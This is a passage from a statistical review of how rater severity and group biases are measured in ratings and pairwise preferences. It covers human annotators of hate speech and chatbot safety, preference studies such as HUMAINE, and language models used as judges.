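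*Detecting Differential Rater Severity in a High-Stakes EFL Classroom Writing Assessment* (Khamboonruang, 2023) used a joint analysis on a small, easily checked case. Three teachers at a Thai university marked essays by 42 students from their own and each other's classes on five criteria. Higher marks meant better writing, so a more severe teacher gave lower marks. The program first estimated each teacher's overall severity, then compared actual and expected total marks for each teacher and class.

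| Teacher | Class | Marks given | Real total | Expected total | Difference | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Own | 70 | 228 | 213.6 | 0.79 logits more lenient | 3.4 |
| 1 | Teacher 3's | 35 | 103 | 110.1 | 0.79 logits more severe | −2.3 |
| 3 | Own | 65 | 216 | 207.1 | 0.51 logits more lenient | 2.1 |
| 3 | Teacher 1's | 70 | 217 | 227.7 | 0.59 logits more severe | −2.5 |

The chi-square statistic for all nine combinations of teacher and class was 35.5, well above the 5% cutoff of 16.9. The evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks, because the test treats the 70 marks in the first row as independent even though they come from only 14 essays.

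Khamboonruang reads the table as showing that teachers 1 and 3 were lenient with their own students and severe with each other's. These findings aren't separate, because the model makes each student's expected total match the observed one, so the three teachers' differences between observed and expected scores must sum to zero for any class. For teacher 1's class, teacher 1 gave 14.4 points more than expected and teacher 3 gave 10.7 fewer, which leaves 3.7 fewer for teacher 2. Teacher 1 may have favoured these students, or the other two may have been unfair to them.

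Each separate fit also has its own zero point, a problem already seen in OpenAI's summarization ratings. The study by Sachdeva and colleagues has the same problem.

### Ratings of comments about one's own group

The Measuring Hate Speech corpus contains 50,070 comments from Reddit, YouTube and Twitter, labelled by 11,143 annotators. Each annotator recorded which groups a comment targeted and answered ten questions about it. The questions covered the comment's sentiment, whether it was respectful, insulting, humiliating or dehumanising, whether it treated the group as inferior, whether it called for violence or genocide, whether it attacked or defended the group, and whether it was hate speech. Together, the answers place comments on a scale from supportive speech to calls for genocide. The annotators also reported their own race, gender, religion, politics and other characteristics.

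Most comments have only a few annotators, but some have more than 50. One of these was a racist insult against a Black woman. Black annotators found it more disrespectful, insulting and humiliating than white annotators did, but the two groups agreed about how violent it was. Sachdeva and colleagues tested in three ways whether such differences occurred throughout the corpus.

| Analysis | Annotations (one person's answers about one comment) | Result |
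|---|---|---|
| Separate fits for comments about Black people and about white people | 19,686 and 7,333 | Black annotators were typically 0.35 logits more sensitive to comments about Black people, and white annotators 0.03 logits less |
| One joint model, with interactions for each annotator | 27,019 | More Black than white annotators were especially sensitive to comments about Black people, and the reverse for comments about white people |
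| One joint model, with interactions for each pair of annotator race and target race | 55,603 | White, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern annotators were significantly more sensitive to comments about their own group |

The first row converts to odds ratios of 1.42 for Black annotators and 0.97 for white annotators. Although the second ratio is close to 1, the analysis can't show whether white annotators treated both kinds of comment alike. Sachdeva and colleagues held the difficulty of the questions constant in both fits to keep them on a common scale, but this doesn't fix the zero point for annotator severity. If each fit set the average severity to zero, as is usual, the typical annotator would show no difference by construction. The typical annotator was white, because white annotators outnumbered Black annotators about eight to one in the corpus.

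Only the difference between the two groups is meaningful. It is 0.35 + 0.03 = 0.38 logits, enough to raise a 50% chance of choosing the higher of two neighbouring answers to 59%. (One sentence in the paper describes both groups as more lenient towards comments about their own race, which is the opposite of its results.)

The estimates for single annotators are much weaker. The first two analyses cover 4,276 people who rated both kinds of comment and who each rated fewer than two comments about white people on average. Most of their interaction terms were not significantly different from zero. Sachdeva and colleagues then looked only at annotators with p-values below 0.10, to check whether the pattern came from testing so many people. This check doesn't rule out chance, since a tenth of all terms would pass it if nobody had any bias. The flagged white and Black annotators differed in opposite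 directions, which is more convincing because chance alone would not produce that pattern.

In the third analysis, the interaction terms together improved the fit (p = 7.6 × 10⁻⁸). The results for white and Black annotators (p = 0.0001 and 0.0007) would remain significant after correcting for tests of eight racial groups, but those for Asian and Middle Eastern annotators (both about 0.02) would not. Latinx annotators showed no significant effect, although there were many of them.

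Liberal, non-religious, female and queer annotators were also relatively more sensitive to comments about Black people. These characteristics correlated only weakly with being Black, so they aren't simply proxies for race. Income and education made no significant difference.

Two limits affect all three analyses. The annotators decided which group a comment targeted, and their agreement on this was only moderate. If Black annotators recognised more veiled attacks on Black people, which comments entered the analysis would partly depend on who labelled them. The commenters' identities are also unknown, so an annotator may have read a reclaimed slur as an attack.

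#### A later analysis of the same corpus

In *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025) analysed only the hate speech question in the public part of the corpus, which has 135,556 labels on 39,565 comments. They compared members of a group with everyone else who had labelled the same comments about that group. Of 29 characteristics, 16 showed a significant difference, with members flagging more in ten cases and less in six.

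Most differences were mild, with an intensity of at most 0.25. Intensity is the share of disagreements in which members flagged more, minus the share in which they flagged less. At 0.25, members gave the stricter label in 62.5% of disagreements. If the two sides disagreed on 20% of comparisons, members would be stricter in 12.5% of all comparisons and more tolerant in 7.5%.

This weakens the idea that people are generally more sensitive to attacks on their own group. It doesn't contradict Sachdeva and colleagues, though, because the method doesn't adjust for how readily a group flags everything, so it can't separate the first two patterns. For example, annotators over 60 might flag comments about old people more often only because they flag all comments more often, and Giorgi and colleagues did find that older annotators flagged more in general.

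The method also counts every pair of labels on a comment, so a comment with 100 labels can contribute thousands of pairs, while one with three labels can contribute at most two. Comments have about 3.5 labels on average, but the standard deviation is 27, so a few comments with very many labels may dominate the results.

### Demographics in the DICES safety ratings

A chatbot's reply may be unsafe without attacking any group, so researchers also ask whether raters' own demographics predict how often they flag replies as unsafe. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues studied this in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), using all 1,340 conversations and 252 raters from the United States and India in the DICES safety ratings. In one conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully agreed. Of the 25 White raters, 36% called the reply unsafe,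 compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. Even this 34-point gap has a margin of error of about ±27 points, and the researchers chose the conversation as an illustration.

They fitted a Bayesian multilevel model to find general patterns. Each rater and each conversation has its own term, drawn from a common distribution, so the model doesn't treat a rater's hundreds of answers as independent evidence about the rater's group. Other terms describe race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection. The full model also lets the effect of race vary with each of the others.

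Homan and colleagues report their results as odds ratios, but they describe a probit model, whose coefficients are not in logits. The figures below are the logarithms of their published numbers. One unit is the model's residual standard deviation, roughly 1.7 logits.

| Comparison | Difference in sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| South Asian and White raters, model without interactions | 1.12 | 0.78 to 1.48 |
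| East Asian and White raters, model without interactions | −0.64 | −1.01 to −0.27 |
| Women and men, model without interactions | 0.22 | −0.02 to 0.46 |
| Gap between women and men among East Asian raters, minus the same gap among White raters | −0.77 | −1.46 to −0.08 |

Homan and colleagues conclude from the full model that race matters mainly in combination with other characteristics. The first two rows don't support this. In a model with interactions, the coefficient for race describes only the reference categories, here men in the first phase of data collection, so a small coefficient doesn't mean that race makes little difference overall.

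But the large difference for South Asian raters may not be an effect of race either, because the model has no term for country and many of them were probably in India. How raters were recruited may matter as well. Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023), in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, analysed earlier ratings of 990 of these conversations by people from two recruitment pools. Indian men in one pool disagreed with each other about twice as much as those in the other (0.123 and 0.056 on the paper's measure of disagreement). That difference was larger than the one between Indian men and Indian women (0.085 and 0.047).

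A demographic effect can transfer poorly to another task, as it does with age. Younger raters called more replies unsafe in DICES, but Giorgi and colleagues found that younger annotators flagged less in the hate speech corpus. They suggest that young people are more used to abusive language online, an explanation that may not apply to a chatbot's misinformation or medical advice.

#### How much demographics explain

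Group averages can differ clearly even when raters within each group differ much more. In the DICES model without interactions, the standard deviation among raters with the same demographics was 0.90, while the average difference between women and men was 0.22. A randomly chosen woman would therefore be more sensitive than a randomly chosen man only about 57% of the time. For South Asian and White raters, the figure is about 81%.

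Homan and colleagues report that their model explained 58.8% of the variation in ratings without demographics and 60.4% with them. This comparison can't show how much demographics matter, because the first model already has a term for each rater, which absorbs any effect of the rater's group. A better measure is how much the unexplained variance between raters falls when the model includes demographics. It was 0.71 without demographics and 0.65 in the full model, a fall of about 8%, but it rose to 0.81 in the model with demographics and no interactions.

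These figures are rough. The 44 raters who didn't state their race probably dropped out of the demographic models, so the models being compared may not cover the same raters. The paper also reports that demographics and data phase alone explain nearly 30% of the variation, which is hard to reconcile with such a small fall. Still, most of the difference between raters seems to be individual, so knowing a rater's demographics is a poor substitute for estimating that rater's own severity.

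Some of the variation occurs within the same person. In the study of two recruitment pools, 19 raters took part again after four months. Eleven of them changed at least ten answers, and one changed 3,199. Ten changes are few among thousands of answers, but 3,199 suggest that the rater was guessing or had changed standards.

#### Small cells

Intersectional analysis divides raters into ever smaller groups. Eight categories of race, two of gender, three of age and three of education make 144 combinations, more than half the number of raters in the study. Even a single category can be small: only ten raters were Indigenous, and perhaps two or three of them had no education beyond high school.

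Homan and colleagues nevertheless highlight their estimate that less education raised Indigenous raters' tendency to flag 3.1 times as much as it did for White raters, with a 94% probability that the effect exists. The 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 15.7, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight effect in the opposite direction to a very large one in the estimated direction. For some other demographic combinations, the interval runs from about 0.04 to 24. The study probably had no raters in those groups, in which case the intervals reflect only the model's prior assumptions.

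More ratings per person would not help much. If individual raters vary with a standard deviation of 0.81, as in the full model, a comparison between ten Indigenous and 48 White raters has a margin of error of at least

1.96 × 0.81 × √(1/10 + 1/48) = 0.55,

however many conversations they rate. With three raters in the smaller group, it is 0.94. A multilevel model can reduce this problem by drawing the group effects from a common distribution too, so that estimates for tiny groups move towards the overall average. Homan and colleagues did this for raters and conversations but not for demographic groups.

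### Responding to more serious harm

The third pattern is that groups can differ in how strongly their ratings rise as content becomes more harmful. In the DICES analysis, the estimated chance that an Indigenous woman would call a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for conversations that experts considered benign to 53% for extreme ones. For White women, it rose by only 11 percentage points. The analysis included only ten Indigenous raters in all, so this difference is worth investigating further but is too weakly supported to generalize to Indigenous people.

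Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, designed two measures of this response, which they call responsiveness to severity. Here "severity" refers to the harm, not the rater. Both measures compare a group's ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4, with a reference that labels each item safe or unsafe.

The first, *monotonic precision area*, measures whether the chance that an item is unsafe according to the reference increases with each higher rating. Rises in that chance increase the score, falls reduce it, and the maximum is 1.

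| Rating | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Monotonic precision area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items the reference calls unsafe, group A | 5% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 0.63 |
| Items the reference calls unsafe, group B | 5% | 45% | 40% | 45% | 80% | 0.48 |

Group B's ratings of 1, 2 and 3 all mean about the same thing, so training a model to prefer a 1 over a 3 from this group would train it on noise, or on a distinction absent from the reference.

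The second measure, *weighted recall area*, equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen safe one. The area under the ROC curve is that probability plus half the probability of a tie, which explains why Mishra and colleagues found that the two measures moved together.

When the researchers simulated raters who moved many of their scores downwards, the first measure hardly changed, but the second, the weighted recall area, fell, partly because shifted scores produce more ties. A low weighted recall area can therefore come from the first pattern, a general difference in sensitivity. Neither measure works well for comparing kinds of harm, because the first also depends on how many items of each kind are unsafe.

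#### The result depends on the reference

Mishra and colleagues applied the measures to safety ratings of AI-generated images by 30 rater groups, each defined by ethnicity, age and gender. They used two references, the labels of trained experts who followed written guidelines and the ratings of all the other groups.

| Reference | Groups with the lowest monotonic precision area | Their weighted recall area |
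|---|---|---|
| Trained experts | Latinx and East Asian | Similar to other groups |
| The other groups of raters | Black | Also the lowest |

With the experts as reference, Latinx and East Asian raters separated safe from unsafe images about as well as other raters, but their higher ratings corresponded less closely to what the experts considered unsafe. The groups' ranking also varied by kind of harm, with Latinx raters scoring lowest for sexual images (0.34, compared with 0.45 for White raters) but second-highest for violent ones (0.29, compared with 0.31).

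Black raters' scores were among the lowest when the reference was everyone else, but not when it was the experts, even though their answers were the same in both analyses. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the experts' guidelines cover harms to historically marginalised groups that the crowd's collective judgment misses. The scores would be the same if the guidelines and Black raters shared an error that the crowd avoided. Mishra and colleagues warn against using low scores to exclude a group.

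They also compared each group's toxicity ratings of 107,620 online comments with those of the other groups. Groups for whom religion was important scored lower on monotonic precision area, and raters aged 18 to 24 scored highest on the two measures combined. Here too, a low score means only that a group's ratings differ from those of the other groups, so a group that noticed a real harm before anyone else would also score low.

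Rater-severity models have the same limit. They can estimate that Black and white annotators differ by 0.38 logits in how they rate comments about their two groups, but the estimate would be identical if Black annotators recognised hatred that others missed, if white annotators were especially quick to see hatred of white people, or if both were true. Giorgi and colleagues describe groups as "overestimating" or "underestimating" hate, but acknowledge that there is no correct label to compare the groups' ratings with. Sachdeva and colleagues recommend training majority annotators to match the sensitivity of minority ones, because minority annotators have experience that others lack. That may be right, but it rests on an argument about experience, not on the model, and the same estimate could support training in the opposite direction.

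## Handling choices between two answers instead of ratings

Many developers show a rater two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use the choices to rank or train systems. A harsh rater who dislikes both answers still has to pick one, so harshness can't lower either system's score. But raters can be biased in other ways, and groups of raters can prefer different systems.

### Why severity cancels

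The standard model for such choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

log-odds of preferring A to B = quality A − quality B.

The Bradley-Terry model is the Rasch model with a second answer in place of the item. If A has quality 1.0 and B has quality 0.6, the difference is 0.4 logits, and raters prefer A about 60% of the time.

Bramley (2007), in *Paired Comparison Methods*, explains why British examination boards adopted paired comparisons to check that their grades meant the same thing. Examiners had previously judged whether each candidate's work met the standard for a grade, but they had different standards in mind. Suppose a rater's impression of an answer is its quality minus the rater's severity, plus a random error. The rater picks A if the following difference is positive:

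(quality A − severity + error A) − (quality B − severity + error B) = quality A − quality B + error A − error B.

The design of a paired comparison removes the rater's severity, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate it, as Andrich pointed out in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling* (1978).

The drawback of choices is that they show which answer is safer but not whether either is safe. Differences between raters also return if raters may declare a tie, because some do so more readily than others. Suppose raters prefer A in 60% of the comparisons where they pick a winner, and each tie counts as half a win. A scores 59% if 10% of comparisons are ties, but only 53.5% if 65% are.

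### Biases that don't cancel

Severity cancels because it affects both answers equally. A bias that affects only one of them remains. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, add three such biases to the model:

log-odds of preferring A = quality A − quality B + position effect + length effect × extra length of A + rater's liking for A − rater's liking for B.

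They fitted it to GPT-4's judgments on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations. The position effect was −0.165 logits, so the answer shown first would win 46% of the time against an equally good one. (The published 95% interval, −0.253 to +0.076, is not centered on this estimate, so its upper limit is probably meant to be −0.076.) The length effect was 0.163 logits, so an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good one would win 54% of the time.

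A system with a real lead of 0.4 logits would therefore win 56% of comparisons if it always appeared first and 64% if it always appeared second. Showing each pair equally often in both orders brings the average back to 60%. In the MT-Bench data, Claude v1 mostly appeared second and Llama 13B mostly first, so the order effect didn't average out. *DIAL* (2026) also includes display order in the model and notes that the comparison design determines whether an analyst can separate its effect from quality.

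A rater's bias towards particular systems is harder to measure. Katoch and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 favoured models from its own family by 0.411 logits. But if GPT-4 made all the choices, an analyst can't separate its bias from the quality of those models using the data alone, so the estimate depends on the extra assumptions used to fit the statistical model. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) models evaluators who favour one group of items, such as male applicants in a hiring test, and the same problem applies if all the evaluators are equally biased. The analyst can only measure this bias by comparing raters who differ in it.

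### Adding a group-by-system term

To compare groups of raters, the analyst gives each group its own liking for each system:

log-odds that group g prefers A = (quality A + g's liking for A) − (quality B + g's liking for B).

Suppose system A's overall advantage is 0.4 logits, and the raters come from two groups of equal size.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking for A | −0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
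| Liking for B | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0 |
| A's advantage | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Share who prefer A | 52% | 67% | 60% |

Group 1 is almost indifferent between A and B, even though the pooled figure suggests a clear favourite. The average would also be 0.4 logits if A's advantage were −0.3 in group 1 and 1.1 in group 2, but group 1 would then prefer B.

Like the interaction terms for rater severity, these terms show only relative differences, so the same value could mean that group 2 especially likes A or that it especially dislikes B. With more systems, a group's liking for each one is measured relative to the average system in the study, so it can change when the evaluator adds new systems.

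To test for group differences, the analyst fits the model with and without these terms and compares the fit, as in logistic regression for DIF. With 28 systems and three groups, there are 27 × 2 = 54 extra terms, so the cutoff for twice the gain in log-likelihood rises from 3.84 for one extra term to about 72.

Bramley describes a simpler check that examination boards can use to find examiners who favour their own board. The analyst fits one model to everyone, then adds up the differences between actual and expected choices for one group. If group 2 chooses between A and B 200 times, the common model predicts 120 choices for A, but the group makes about 134. The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 6.9, so the excess is 2.0 standard deviations. This calculation assumes that the choices are independent, which they may not be if a few raters made most of them.

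### Matching through shared prompts

With preference data, matching means that both groups judge the same pairs of answers. Otherwise, a difference in what the groups ask about can look like a difference in taste. In the next example, younger and older raters agree completely about each topic.

| | Prefer A on recipes | Prefer A on politics | Mix of prompts | Prefer A overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
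| Younger raters | 70% | 50% | 80% recipes | 66% |
| Older raters | 70% | 50% | 20% recipes | 54% |

Matching by topic removes the 12-point gap here, but prompts on the same topic can still differ. With shared pairs, the analyst can use

log-odds of choosing A = gap for this pair of answers + group's extra liking for A over B.

The first term covers everything about the prompt and the two answers that affects all raters alike. Each pair of answers serves the same purpose as a score band in the Mantel-Haenszel procedure. If the group term still improves the fit, differences between prompts can't explain the improvement. Randomly reassigning the raters' group labels is again a useful way to check whether the improvement is due to chance.

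The analyst can next ask which features of the answers cause the disagreement. Suppose the groups differ by 0.6 logits on shared prompts, and A's answers are 1.5 standard deviations longer than B's. If group 2's preference for longer answers is 0.3 logits per standard deviation stronger than group 1's, length explains 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 logits, which leaves 0.15. A longer answer may also be more complete, and completeness is part of quality, so the remaining 0.15 isn't necessarily the groups' "true" disagreement. Psychologists have long included features in their models this way, for example to find out which properties make a sound unpleasant, as *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) describes.

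System quality must stay in the model during this step because omitting it can distort the estimated effect of other traits. In *The State of HUMAINE*, a June 2026 report from Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, one standard deviation more flattery multiplied an answer's odds of winning by 1.33, but by only 1.12 after Prolific adjusted for how strong each system was. Prolific attributes the difference to weak systems that flatter, but that would have made the first figure smaller, so the more flattering systems were probably the stronger ones.

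### Finding groups without choosing them in advance

The groups that disagree may not be the ones the evaluator thought of. Strobl, Wickelmaier and Zeileis (2011), in *Accounting for Individual Differences in Bradley-Terry Models by Means of Recursive Partitioning*, developed a method that searches for them:

1. Fit a Bradley-Terry model to all raters.
2. For each recorded characteristic, such as age, test whether the estimated qualities change with it.
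3. If any test is significant after correction for multiple testing, split the raters by the characteristic with the smallest p-value, at the point that most improves the fit.
4. Repeat within each part until no test is significant or the parts are too small.

In their example, 192 people judged the attractiveness of six finalists in a German modelling show by choosing between photographs in all 15 possible pairs. The method first separated raters over 52 from the rest. It then split the younger raters by whether they had watched the season regularly, and split those who hadn't by gender. The researchers had recruited equal numbers of people above and below 30, but comparing those two groups would have put the age boundary in the wrong place. The test adds up each rater's deviations before looking for a pattern, so it doesn't treat one person's 15 choices as if they came from 15 people.

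The same method can be used to search for kinds of material on which a ranking changes. *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026) used it to group datasets, and an AI evaluator could use it to group prompts.

These trees can use only recorded characteristics. *Mixture models* instead assume that raters belong to hidden types with different preferences, and estimate the types from the choices. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference learning, cites a proof that choices between two answers can't identify such types, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. For example, if 60% of anonymous choices favour A, every rater could have a 60% chance of choosing A, or 60% of raters could always choose A while the rest always choose B.

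| What the raters are like | Choose A | Make the same choice twice | Would say "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A with a probability of 60% | 60% | 52% | 0% |
| 60% always choose A and 40% always choose B | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| 20% always choose A and the rest guess | 60% | 60% | 80% |

These populations look identical when each person makes only one forced choice. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) concludes that a better estimator can't tell them apart, and treats repeated choices by the same person and the option to abstain as separate sources of information. An evaluator who wants to find hidden types should therefore ask some raters the same question twice.

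### The HUMAINE study

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) applied a group-by-system model to data from HUMAINE, their study comparing 28 chatbots with 23,404 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. They recruited participants through Prolific by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, with at least 1,848 comparisons in each of 22 groups.

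Participants chose their own topic and sent at least three messages, each to two anonymous chatbots at once. They then picked a winner or declared a tie, both overall and on task performance, communication style, fluidity, and trust and safety.

The model gives each chatbot a quality and adds adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. If η is one chatbot's total advantage over another, the probabilities of a win, a tie and a loss are proportional to

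e^η, ν and e^−η,

where a larger ν means more ties. The odds of a win against a loss are e^η / e^−η = e^(2η), so an advantage of 0.2 on this scale is 0.4 logits. The adjustments start from the assumption that group differences are small, which keeps noise from producing large ones.

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best. Age divided participants most.

| Characteristic | Average difference between a chatbot's rank in one group and its overall rank |
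|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Political affiliation | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

Among participants aged 18 to 34, Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first in the US and second in the UK. Among those aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth and tenth. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older participants and came first in the older groups in both countries.

Ranks can make these disagreements look larger than they are, because many of the lower-ranked chatbots were statistically indistinguishable. If neighbouring chatbots were 0.05 logits apart, a preference of 0.14 logits for one of them would move it up 2.8 places but raise its win rate in an even match only from 50% to 53.5%.

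The share of ties rose from 9.7% among the youngest participants to 12.5% among the oldest. The model uses the same tie parameter ν for every age, so older participants' greater readiness to declare a tie can appear as weaker preferences between chatbots. On trust and safety, 65% of comparisons were ties, so a group with 2,000 comparisons would have only about 700 decisive ones, or 50 per chatbot. HUMAINE therefore provides little evidence about whether groups disagree on safety.

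#### Could participants' own prompts explain the differences?

Both chatbots received the same messages in each comparison, so neither had an easier conversation. But younger and older participants may have asked about different things, and Magistral may be better at what younger people ask. The age gap would then arise without any difference in taste, as in the recipes example.

Petrova and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify the conversations by subject afterwards. Health was the most common subject (12.9%), followed by sports (8.8%). An analyst could add a term for each combination of chatbot and subject and check whether the age differences shrink. A stronger test would be to have older participants judge younger participants' conversations, and vice versa.

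The model also assumes that age, ethnicity and politics have separate effects that add up. The researchers checked this using tie rates. In the US, combinations of age and politics explained 7% of the variation in tie rates between groups, while combinations of politics and ethnicity explained 41%. In the UK the figures were 35% and 50%, though some UK groups were tiny, with 26 observations for Black supporters of Reform UK. Tie rates show how decisive people are, not which chatbot they prefer, so the check leaves open whether the effects on preferences add up.

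#### The 2026 update

Prolific's June report covers 51 chatbots and 50,769 decisive votes. It states that demographics explain only about 1% of how people judge, yet DeepSeek's models ranked three to four places higher in the US than in the UK, and Claude Opus models ranked three to four places higher in the UK than in the US. Prolific explains that a group's preference can be too small to predict one person's vote but still change the group's ranking.

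The arithmetic is right, but the 1% comes from how participants weighed the different questions and how much they wrote in their comments, not from which chatbot they chose. Prolific also found that the five questions related to one another in nearly the same way in every demographic group. This suggests that the groups understood the questions similarly, but they could still prefer different chatbots.

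Prolific's predictions of which answer would win were right about 66% of the time, and mixture models didn't improve them. Prolific has not yet asked people to repeat their comparisons, so the errors could come from people guessing or from stable tastes that its data don't capture.

### Preference data with shared prompts

Some recent datasets avoid the problem of participants writing their own prompts by having several people judge the same prompt and answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 choices by 3,603 annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people chose between the same answers. PRISM, an earlier dataset with 1,500 annotators, has only one annotator per prompt, so it can't be used to compare different people's choices on the same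 prompt.

Annotators chose among four answers instead of two. The Bradley-Terry model extends to this case by making the chance of choosing A

e^(quality A) / (sum of e^quality over all four answers).

Rater severity still cancels, because it divides every term by the same amount. An analyst could test whether age or gender groups within one country choose differently from the same four answers, but the test would compare kinds of answers more than competing systems. For the opening prompts, one model wrote three of the answers under instructions to represent diverse values, and the fourth was a default answer from Llama.

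The researchers gave those instructions because groups can't reveal a disagreement if all the answers express the same values. With ordinary sampling, only 15% of sets of four answers included any that reflected traditional values. Asking one model for diverse answers raised the share to 60%. So when groups appear to agree about two chatbots, it may only be because the chatbots gave similar answers.

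Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) also used fixed questions to compare Democrats and Republicans. In it, 10,007 Americans made 180,126 judgments of the political slant of 24 models on 30 topics. Supporters of both parties saw nearly all the models as leaning towards Democratic views. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, participants saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Instructing the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, particularly among Republicans. Different prompts can't explain this difference between the parties, but the difference is in how slanted people found the answers, not which answers they preferred.

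Small groups give imprecise estimates even when a study is well designed. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a study of marketing ideas, rankings were similar across age groups from 25 to 64. GPT-4o came first among people aged 18 to 24 and 65 to 74, but these groups supplied only 192 and 97 evaluations. Even if all 97 evaluations had compared the same two systems, the margin of error on the win rate would be about 10 percentage points.

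## Auditing models that act as raters

Many evaluations use an LLM judge as the rater, and it can be as strict, inconsistent or biased as a person. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a framework for automated scoring that treats a machine as another rater and requires developers to show the machine's agreement, severity and fairness.

The many-facet model gives each judge its own severity term. *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2025) applies it to ten language models and two certified human raters, who all scored the same 120 texts by 30 students of Chinese. One of the human raters had also coached the models with scored examples, so the models' agreement with that rater partly reflects the coaching.

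### What agreement leaves out

Developers usually validate a judge by measuring how well its scores agree with people's, often with a correlation. Suppose people give three essays 500, 600 and 700 points, and a judge gives them 350, 450 and 550. The correlation is a perfect 1, but with a pass mark of 600, people pass two essays and the judge passes none. Weighted kappa falls when a judge is too strict, but it doesn't show whether the judge is too strict or too lenient, or by how much.

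Raters can agree on quality but differ in which cases are hard for them to judge. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted one many-facet model to ratings of 1,600 summaries by eight people and another to ratings of the same summaries by 17 small open-weight judges. They then measured how far each summary's ratings were from the fitted model's predictions. Between the larger judges and the three human experts, the estimates of quality correlated at 0.69, but the sizes of these deviations correlated at only 0.09.

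Noise explains part of that low figure, because three experts give only a rough estimate of how hard a summary is to judge. But the LLM judges and the people also differed systematically. Using all the raters, Cong and colleagues called a rating task hard for a group if its deviation was above that group's median. Checking a summary's facts against the source was hard for the LLM judges in 75% of cases and for people in 51%. Rating coherence was hard for the judges in 35% and for people in 57%.

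### Nine judges on a human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, tested nine language models on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which earlier researchers had used to study annotators' identities. They fixed the hatefulness of each comment and the difficulty of each question at the values estimated from human ratings, and then estimated the judges' severities:

log-odds of the more hateful of two neighbouring answers = hatefulness (from people) − question difficulty (from people) − judge severity − threshold.

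All nine judges had a lower severity than the median human rater. High ratings mean more hate on this scale, so the judges flagged comments more readily than people did. Their severities ranged from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. When a rater with severity 0 has a 50% chance of choosing the more hateful answer, GPT-5.4 has a 54% chance and Llama a 78% chance.

These averages cover ten questions, and the judges' severity varied across them. They applied the label "hate speech" more readily than their overall severity predicted, but they were generally less likely to label a comment as dehumanising or as a call for violence or genocide. One comment swore at an immigrant and told them to learn the language. About 65% of people called it dehumanising, but only two of the nine judges did. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the judges read the questions about extreme content more literally.

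When the judges set their own scale, without the human values, the thresholds for dehumanisation, violence and genocide were out of order, so the five answer options didn't work as an ordered scale. The judges still agreed well with one another about violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76 (1 is perfect agreement).

A judge's severity also depends on its prompt. Reversing the order of the questions made four of the nine judges significantly more severe. It affected GPT-OSS 120B the most, lowering its odds of choosing the more hateful answer by a factor of 1.84, which would reduce a 50% chance to 35%. Asking one question at a time made MiniMax M2.5 less severe by 0.63 logits.

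### Severity by target identity

To test whether severity depends on which group a comment targets, Sachdeva and Boudol had the judges rate 5,990 comments for which at least 75% of the human raters had agreed on a single target group. They then added a term for each of the 126 combinations of nine judges and 14 groups.

| Comments about | Compared with the judge's usual severity |
|---|---|
| Muslims | All nine judges flagged more readily |
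| Jewish people | Most judges flagged more readily |
| Gay people | Most judges flagged less readily |
| Black people | Judges with lower scores on a general capability index flagged more readily, and those with higher scores generally flagged less readily |

Sachdeva and Boudol report that 82 of the 126 terms were significant. Chance alone would produce about 6 significant terms at the 5% level, or about 13 at the 10% level, which their chart also marks.

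The true number is probably lower than 82, because the tests seem to treat a judge's ten answers about one comment as independent, even though the judge gives all ten in a single response. If the answers have a correlation of 0.5 that the model doesn't explain, they carry as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent answers, and the standard errors should be about 2.3 times as large. A term that looked four standard errors from zero would then be 1.7 away.

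The overall finding would hold after correcting for the correlated answers. The correction divides the chi-square statistic for all the terms together, 2,723, by 5.5. The result is 495, still far above the 5% cutoff of about 163.

#### What the human anchor does to the result

A significant term shows that a judge differs from the human raters, who may themselves treat the groups differently. Each comment's hatefulness is fixed at a value derived from their ratings. If people are 0.4 logits too severe towards comments about Muslims, and so flag too few of them, those comments' fixed values will be 0.4 logits too low. A judge that treats every group alike will then seem to flag these comments too readily.

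| | Human shift in severity for this group | Judge's shift | Measured term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the judge is biased | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
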